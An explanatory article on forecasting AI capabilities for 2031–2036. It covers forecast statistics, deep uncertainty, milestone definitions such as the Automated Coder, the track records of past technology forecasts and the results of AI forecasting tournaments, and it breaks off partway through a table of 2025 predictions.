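# Forecasting AI capabilities five to ten years ahead when the trajectory is unclear

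## What does it mean to forecast AI capabilities five to ten years ahead?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Academics survey researchers, users of prediction websites bet or vote on dates, and a few small research groups build mathematical models of AI progress. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, calls the field immature, partly because it has no stock of settled forecasts to check its methods against.

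At the end of 2026, "five to ten years ahead" means roughly 2031 to 2036. Readers can judge a forecast for those years only if they know which number the forecaster is giving, what event it refers to, and what the forecaster has assumed. Forecasters are often vague about at least one of these, and some of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from that vagueness alone.

### Mode, median and mean

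The simplest forecast is a *point estimate*, which gives one number or year without showing how uncertain it is. A *forecast distribution* spreads probability over the possible values or dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasting group is called the AI Futures Project, publishes a distribution for the arrival of AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, examines the version current at the time. That distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

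The shape of the curve explains this. It climbs steeply over the first few years and then falls away slowly over decades, because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen very late. Statisticians call such a curve right-skewed, and on a right-skewed curve the usual summary numbers come apart. The *mode* is the single most probable year, here 2028. The *median* is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, here 2030. The *mean* is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability, and it depends heavily on the far end of the curve. As a rough illustration, suppose that the earlier half of Kokotajlo's probability averages 2028, that the next 40% averages 2037, and that the last tenth averages 2070. Counted in years from 2030, the mean is then

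0.5 × (−2) + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8,

or about 2036. Move the average of the last tenth out to 2130 and the mean becomes 2042, while the mode and the median stay where they were. If the forecaster allows any chance at all that the event never happens, the mean has no finite value. For dates, then, the median is usually the safer summary.

Forecasters often show their uncertainty with an *80% interval*, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of the event. The true date should fall outside the interval one time in five. Kokotajlo's interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In December 2025, his colleague Eli Lifland forecast the full automation of coding, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. His interval extends five years before the median and more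 than fifty after it, so a "plus or minus" cannot express it. The median alone cannot convey the spread either, because, as Forethought remarks, almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

Confusion between these numbers has already misled the public. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a story of very rapid AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team, explained that they set the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had moved to 2028 and other members had later medians. When the group released a new model, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old mode with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date is not a mode, and it can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations.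 The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected the comparison by listing the medians side by side, which showed that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur, and about four in five of her 80% intervals should contain the true value. Measuring calibration takes many settled questions, so a single outcome shows very little. Kokotajlo gave even odds that the AI he described would arrive by the end of 2030, so if it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence that he is poorly calibrated. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody has a track record on AGI. The prediction site Metaculus has a good record on questions that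 have come due, but those questions were better specified than the arrival of AGI, and most looked much less far ahead.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

An insurer can predict quite accurately how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost of business. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. The arrival of human-level AI is the unmeasurable kind, because there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency.

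*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough to make a situation deeply uncertain, and long-range AI forecasting involves all three.

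Researchers disagree about how to model AI progress. A widely used measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Some researchers think it grows exponentially, and others think it grows faster. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that switching to the plain exponential, with everything else fixed, delayed full coding automation in his model by five years, to 2034. As for the probabilities, the AI Futures Project warns that only some of the inputs to its *AI Futures Model* (2025) rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. People who accept the same forecast may still disagree about how good or bad the outcomes are. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

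Forecasters can still write down a distribution under these conditions, as Kokotajlo does. But his 27%, unlike the 27% in an actuary's table, is one person's judgement across rival models, and someone equally well informed may reach another figure without having made a mistake. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Lempert and colleagues concluded that a policy tuned closely to a "best guess" may fail when something surprising happens, since the forces that matter decades from now may be unlike those that matter today.

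### What the forecast is about

Some forecasts are about a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. These forecasts are exact and can usually be checked soon, but someone can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about AI's effects outside the test, such as its effect on jobs. For example, OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from realistic tasks in a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the model's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

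Other forecasts concern a milestone, a level of ability that the forecaster defines in words. Milestones are closer to what people care about, but someone has to decide when AI has reached one. Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan for it, but once the mist starts to thicken they can't tell at which step they entered the cloud. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

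"AI that automates AI research" could describe any of three thresholds that Cotra defines. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can make some progress, however slow, with no humans at all. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. Cotra thought that AI research was close to adequacy, guessed that parity would take perhaps two more years from there, and allowed up to another year for supremacy.

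Forecasts may also be about AI's effects on society, such as mass unemployment or a doubling of the rate of technological progress. These effects depend on the technology and on much else.

Sarma and colleagues describe stages that an AI capability passes through. In the first, the capability *exists*, probably only inside the company that developed it. It reaches *deployment* when people use it widely in products and workplaces, and *transformation* when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states. A computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct, since the first is predicting when a capability will exist and the second when it will affect society.

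The length of each stage is uncertain. After American factories began adopting electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The stage that matters also depends on the decision. A system that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, whereas a ministry of labour can wait for some evidence from the labour market.

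The wording of a question can also shift the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment time doesn't explain the difference, because the second question asked when all occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from the wording, and it would be a mistake to read the two medians as compatible views of two separate events.

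### Three milestones with exact tests

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. To test whether a future AI meets one, it imagines that AI being used in the present, so that the standard doesn't change as companies reorganise around AI. The tests below date from December 2025.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as all the human coders would without AI |
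| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The AI can do all of a company's AI research and development, so that its human researchers have nothing left to add | The AI qualifies as an AC and, with a further 1% of computing power, matches the research judgement of a staff on which everyone is as good as the best person |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time |

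"Research judgement" here means skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, which the group calls research taste. Kokotajlo's distribution that peaks in 2028 was a forecast of TED-AI.

All of these milestones belong to RAND's first stage. TED-AI could exist in one company's data centre while nearly every remote worker still had a job. AC is also weaker than it may sound. It is defined by comparison with human coders who have no AI, so it is close to Cotra's parity, and a company with an AC might still have good reason to employ its engineers.

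Forecasts of these milestones need to include the date they were made, because they can change within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many published dates depend on conditions that headlines leave out. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that its documentation had implied its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its members had been assuming there would be none. Its forecasts now explicitly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

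Two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different probabilities because they disagree about politics. Suppose one gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2032 if nobody deliberately slows AI development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A colleague who accepts both of her conditional estimates but puts the chance of a slowdown at 50% will arrive at 40%.

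The condition also explains how Kokotajlo can expect superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within a few years while campaigning to delay it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, describe his group's "Plan A" as a proposal for roughly a decade of slower, more open development. His forecast assumes that the world does not adopt this plan.

Making a forecast conditional on governments not intervening makes it clearer, but if they do intervene, nobody can judge whether it was right. It is also not always clear which events to exclude. Sarma and colleagues list several ways the present pace might end, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. A forecast of what is technically feasible should clearly include the possibility of a plateau and exclude regulation, but a collapse in investment could be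 treated either way. Anyone who uses such a forecast for planning has to add the excluded possibilities back in.

### Why five to ten years is an awkward range

A forecast for the next year or two can draw on what already exists, such as chips on order, data centres under construction and methods that laboratories are trying out. Most of that evidence is missing for a forecast five to ten years ahead. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in the inputs to AI will slow in the near future, as companies meet the limits of chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. It also offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. Since 2024 AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and time horizons have grown faster over the same period. By the rule of thumb,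 this two-year-old pattern will probably continue for about two more years, well short of the eight that a forecast for 2034 must cover.

The methods used to build AI may change. Forethought points out that transformers, the type of neural network on which today's language models run, did not exist nine years before its essay. Anyone forecasting the AI of 2026 in early 2017 did so without knowing about the technique that mattered most, and the next nine years could bring as large a change.

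People still have to plan five to ten years ahead. A doctorate, a change of career or a new field of research takes years to produce results, and a power station built for data centres will run for decades. Forethought estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. The effects of a law can depend even more on when powerful AI arrives. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. If the restrictions would help were powerful AI to come early, they might still backfire if it came late, because by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives a 28% chance that TED-AI exists by the end of the current presidential term in January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. A student or legislator starting now therefore has reason to plan both for TED-AI arriving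 within that period and for it not arriving.

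## How well have people forecast other fast-moving technologies?

Nobody can grade today's AI forecasts for the 2030s yet, but many older forecasts of other technologies have reached their target dates. They are less informative than one might hope, mostly because few of the forecasters wrote predictions that could later be checked.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come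 true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. It rated human hibernation for months or years lowest, and also rated mining with nuclear explosives poorly. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computers and communication, so the other eight fields together must have scored below 45%. The economist John Kay sees the same split. He thinks anyone who in 1966 had extended the historical pace of change would have expected far more progress than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

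Albright advises looking for sustained trends in which falling costs let more people innovate, which in turn keeps the trend going. Such trends are much easier to identify in hindsight. If Kay is right, progress in transport and materials also looked sustained in the 1960s.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book suggests they didn't. They called its 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put each of the hundred "very likely" innovations above 83%. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question, they are usually right 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 45%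 for Kahn and Wiener.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be graded

Even this result is shaky, because many items on the list were vague. The panel disagreed most about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence but could not find a study without serious flaws that graded a large and varied set of forecasts of ten years or more.

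Vague wording was the most obvious problem. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether that would include a chess computer or a program that could only do well on IQ tests. Some forecasters were more careful. One wrote in 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. But even an exact forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collected the data. Another forecaster expected 400 cities to have more than a million people in 2000, but graders working for Muehlhauser found two sources, neither with a figure for that year.

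Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't check the calibration of most. A high share of correct forecasts may mean little, since anyone can be right often by predicting the obvious. To judge skill, graders would need to know what a simple rule or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time, and they rarely do. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent forecasting exercises ever went back to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. People who argue about long-range forecasting therefore tend to rely on unrepresentative anecdotes, with optimists citing old forecasts that now look prescient and pessimists citing famous failures.

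*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is one of the more systematic attempts to identify what makes technology forecasts accurate. It grew out of a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense and tested whether nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, were associated with accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that forecasters who extended numerical trends predicted the timing of events better than those who relied on opinion.

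Part of the apparent advantage of trend methods may not be real, because forecasters chose their own methods, and a quantity with a long run of data is probably easier to predict by any method. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts of computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. More usefully for AI, they found that predicted events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. Moving every forecast date earlier, or every date later, would therefore not improve accuracy on average.

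They even concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds their model of a random guess unconvincing. Someone guessing at random among three possible answers will be right a third of the time, but it is much less clear what a random guess would be when the question is what year something will happen.

### Political forecasts over twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking people for numerical probabilities on exact questions and then waiting for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and conduct a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997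 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them were specialists in nuclear weapons and nine were specialists in border disputes or secession.

The researchers used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared the participants with a simple rule that assigns every country a probability equal to the average frequency of change for the period. This comparison was demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

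| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: simple rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone's accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and it fell faster on questions about borders. The nuclear specialists kept their advantage even at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% probability to changes that happened within that time, compared with 52% from the others, and they gave lower probabilities than the others to changes that did not happen. Their skill was mainly in picking the right countries. One participant wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but had strong reasons not to, and singled out South Asia and North Korea. *Exploring the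 limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up from the same team, reports that a government would have done better to follow the nuclear specialists, however high a probability it required before acting. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

These results are encouraging, but they rest on very few events. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe their questions as easy ones from "a placid period of history". Their study is good evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead when little changes. AI is much harder to forecast because so much of it changes within a year.

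### Trends that held and advances that stalled

Some technologies have changed quickly and still been predictable. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes a 38-year series in which the cost of a transistor fell by an average of about 39% a year. The price of solar power has fallen more slowly but for longer. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price has fallen by roughly 10% a year.

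Official and academic forecasters were slow to believe the solar trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that the standard models of energy and the economy systematically overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how much of it people would install. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz that one reason is that experts risk ridicule if they say a cost will drop 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar has fallen that much before.

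Extending the trend can go wrong too. In 2015 the International Energy Agency had a scenario meant to favour renewables in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that if solar output kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of all energy by 2027. At the end of 2026 it still supplies far less than that. They had correctly warned that output is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

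Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power and were too optimistic. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, while the actual cost of nuclear electricity generally rose. Extending the cost trend would at least have got the direction right. Because the errors for the two technologies ran in opposite directions, no single correction would have fixed both.

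The trend in airliner speeds misled people about supersonic travel. Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, and Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, seemed to continue the trend. Engineers had proved that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but Concorde burned a lot of fuel, its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land, and too few people would pay to fly on it. Airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor, and today's airliners fly at about the speed of those of the 1960s.

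### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert and trend-model forecasts for six energy technologies that had both. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, they compared one expert-based method with four model-based methods. They produced forecasts as they would have looked at various past dates and checked them against actual costs in 2019. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, which makes the study unusually relevant to forecasting AI five to ten years ahead.

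The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, a confidence their record did not justify. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policy and by social and market forces. Past prices could not have revealed this change. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied a single period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. The six technologies all benefit from the same climate policies, so the results are closer to one independent test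 than to six.

Experts seem to be better at describing a technology than at predicting its price, so forecasters may still be able to use their descriptions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much of it engineers must customise for each site. Researchers then use the history of similar technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

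Agreement between forecasting models can be misleading. The two best-known rules are Moore's law, which in its general form holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, which holds that it falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both has little more reason to trust it. For a young technology, reasonable models may disagree sharply. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, and finds that projections differ substantially depending on whether the model assumes that different designs and regions learn from one another, even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

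### How forecast errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond went further and calculated how large a trend forecast's error should be for each number of years ahead. They use the logarithm of a technology's cost, which turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line. In their model, called a *random walk with drift*, the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation K. They are also permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old line.

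Suppose a forecaster has seen m yearly changes in log cost. Her best estimate of the drift is their average, which has variance K²/m. To forecast t years ahead, she adds t times this estimate to today's log cost. Her forecast can be wrong in two ways.

- Future shocks accumulate. The sum of t independent shocks has a variance of tK².
- Her estimate of the drift is slightly off, and she repeats the mistake t times. This contributes a variance of t² × K²/m.

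Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift, and these are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add up:

error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

With five yearly changes as data, the standard error is √1.2 K, or about 1.1K, at one year, √10 K, or 3.2K, at five years, and √30 K, or 5.5K, at ten years. The second term, which comes from error in the estimated trend, grows much faster than the first, which comes from future shocks. The two are equal when t equals m, so trend error contributes more than future shocks when the forecast covers more years than the data. At ten years, it accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

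For example, the log price of solar panels fell by about 0.10 a year, with K at about 0.15. If that trend continued for ten years, the price would be 37% of today's. A forecaster with only five yearly changes to work from would have an 80% interval from 13% to 105% of today's price, so she could not quite rule out a price rise. With the 33 years of data that Farmer and Lafond had, the interval narrows to between 18% and 74%.

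To test the formula, the researchers collected 66 cost series, for products ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Treating each past year in turn as the present, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead. Using more years of history, up to 16, reduced the errors, as it should if the underlying trends are fairly stable.

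But the errors were larger than the simple formula implies. A forecaster has to estimate K as well as the drift, which with m = 5 doubles the expected squared error relative to her estimate of K. The actual squared errors were about twice that. Farmer and Lafond attribute this further gap to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, and they added a term for it. They chose its size to match the errors, so the good fit is partly guaranteed, although a single value fit all 20 distances. Together the two corrections double the standard error, from 5.5 to about 11 times the estimated noise at ten years. Beyond 11 years or so, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, but there are few data at those distances.

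A more serious limitation is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity. They decided whether each technology was improving from its full record, which included years that were still in the future for the imagined forecaster. Their error ranges therefore apply only to technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known whether nuclear power would be one of them.

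### What carries over to AI

Short records cause the same problem whatever the trend measures. With three or fewer yearly changes, a forecaster can't reliably estimate how noisy the trend is, and the expected squared forecast error relative to the estimated noise is not finite.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster do so less steadily. On their fitted line, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log terms. For a technology that improves 65% a year, or 0.5 in log terms, K is typically 0.40. If the trend held, that technology would improve about 150-fold over ten years, but with five years of data the 80% interval runs from 9-fold to about 2,500-fold, even before the two corrections. Experience with other fast-moving technologies therefore gives reason to expect wide ranges for AI.

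Cost curves apply directly to some inputs to AI, such as memory chips and transistors, but less easily to what AI can do. A price is a single quantity with a unit that everyone accepts, and half the price means the same thing to every buyer. Even with prices, Farmer and Lafond had trouble keeping their units constant, because a television set from 1970 and one from 1990 are hardly the same product.

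This problem is far worse for AI capability, since nobody agrees on what "twice as capable" means. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and going from 40% to 50% may be easier or harder than going from 80% to 90%. Forecasters can choose a unit, such as the time horizon, but progress that looks steady in one unit may seem to accelerate in another.

Price forecasts also have a clear threshold. Solar power becomes the cheaper choice when its cost drops below that of coal, and Farmer and Lafond could calculate the probability of this for any given year. The AI milestones that matter most, such as the Automated Coder, don't correspond to an agreed score on any benchmark. A forecaster who extends a capability trend therefore has to guess both how far the trend will go and how far it must go to reach the milestone, and the Farmer-Lafond formula covers only the first.

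## How have forecasts of AI turned out?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of the predicted dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included an estimate of when it would arrive. They found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, but none for the theory that people expect it just before their own deaths.

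They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had apparently mistaken a column on how each person reached a prediction for one on whether the person was an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong later compared better-defined groups, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

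People who publish predictions may be unusually optimistic. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The famous early predictions were bolder. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five of them, starting with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers expected ten scientists to make a significant advance in one summer.

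Prominent people still predict that AI will advance sooner than it does. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss, along with three predictions for 2025 from heads of AI companies. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. By September 2026 only one of the site's five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site's editors choose the loudest predictions they can find, and a prediction of a breakthrough by next year can only be wrong by being too early. Forecasts on questions set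 by someone else give a fairer picture.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

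Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was the Olympiad gold medal, which AI systems earned in July 2025.

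| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were far from independent. Language models became much better at reasoning, which raised all the scores, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating the results as independent would exaggerate the surprise, giving all four together a chance of about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 2 in 1,000 on the experts'. If the results are seen as mostly one surprise, the experts did not do badly, since things with a 25% chance happen quite often. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to excuse, especially on the Olympiad.

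The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

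Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and probably beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The questions favored these simple rules, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

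The organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-run forecasters hold particular views about the long run. They compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The tournament therefore gives little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. A second batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists; superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. According to the announcement of the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, so the low figures on AI were probably not careless guesses.

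In an earlier contest, begun in 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and progress was again faster than they expected. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both groups repeatedly underestimated progress, though which group did worse seems to depend on the contest and on who counts as an expert.

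### Forecasts for 2025

The record looks better for people who already expected rapid progress. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict what would happen in AI in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the outcomes. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the true value.

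| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
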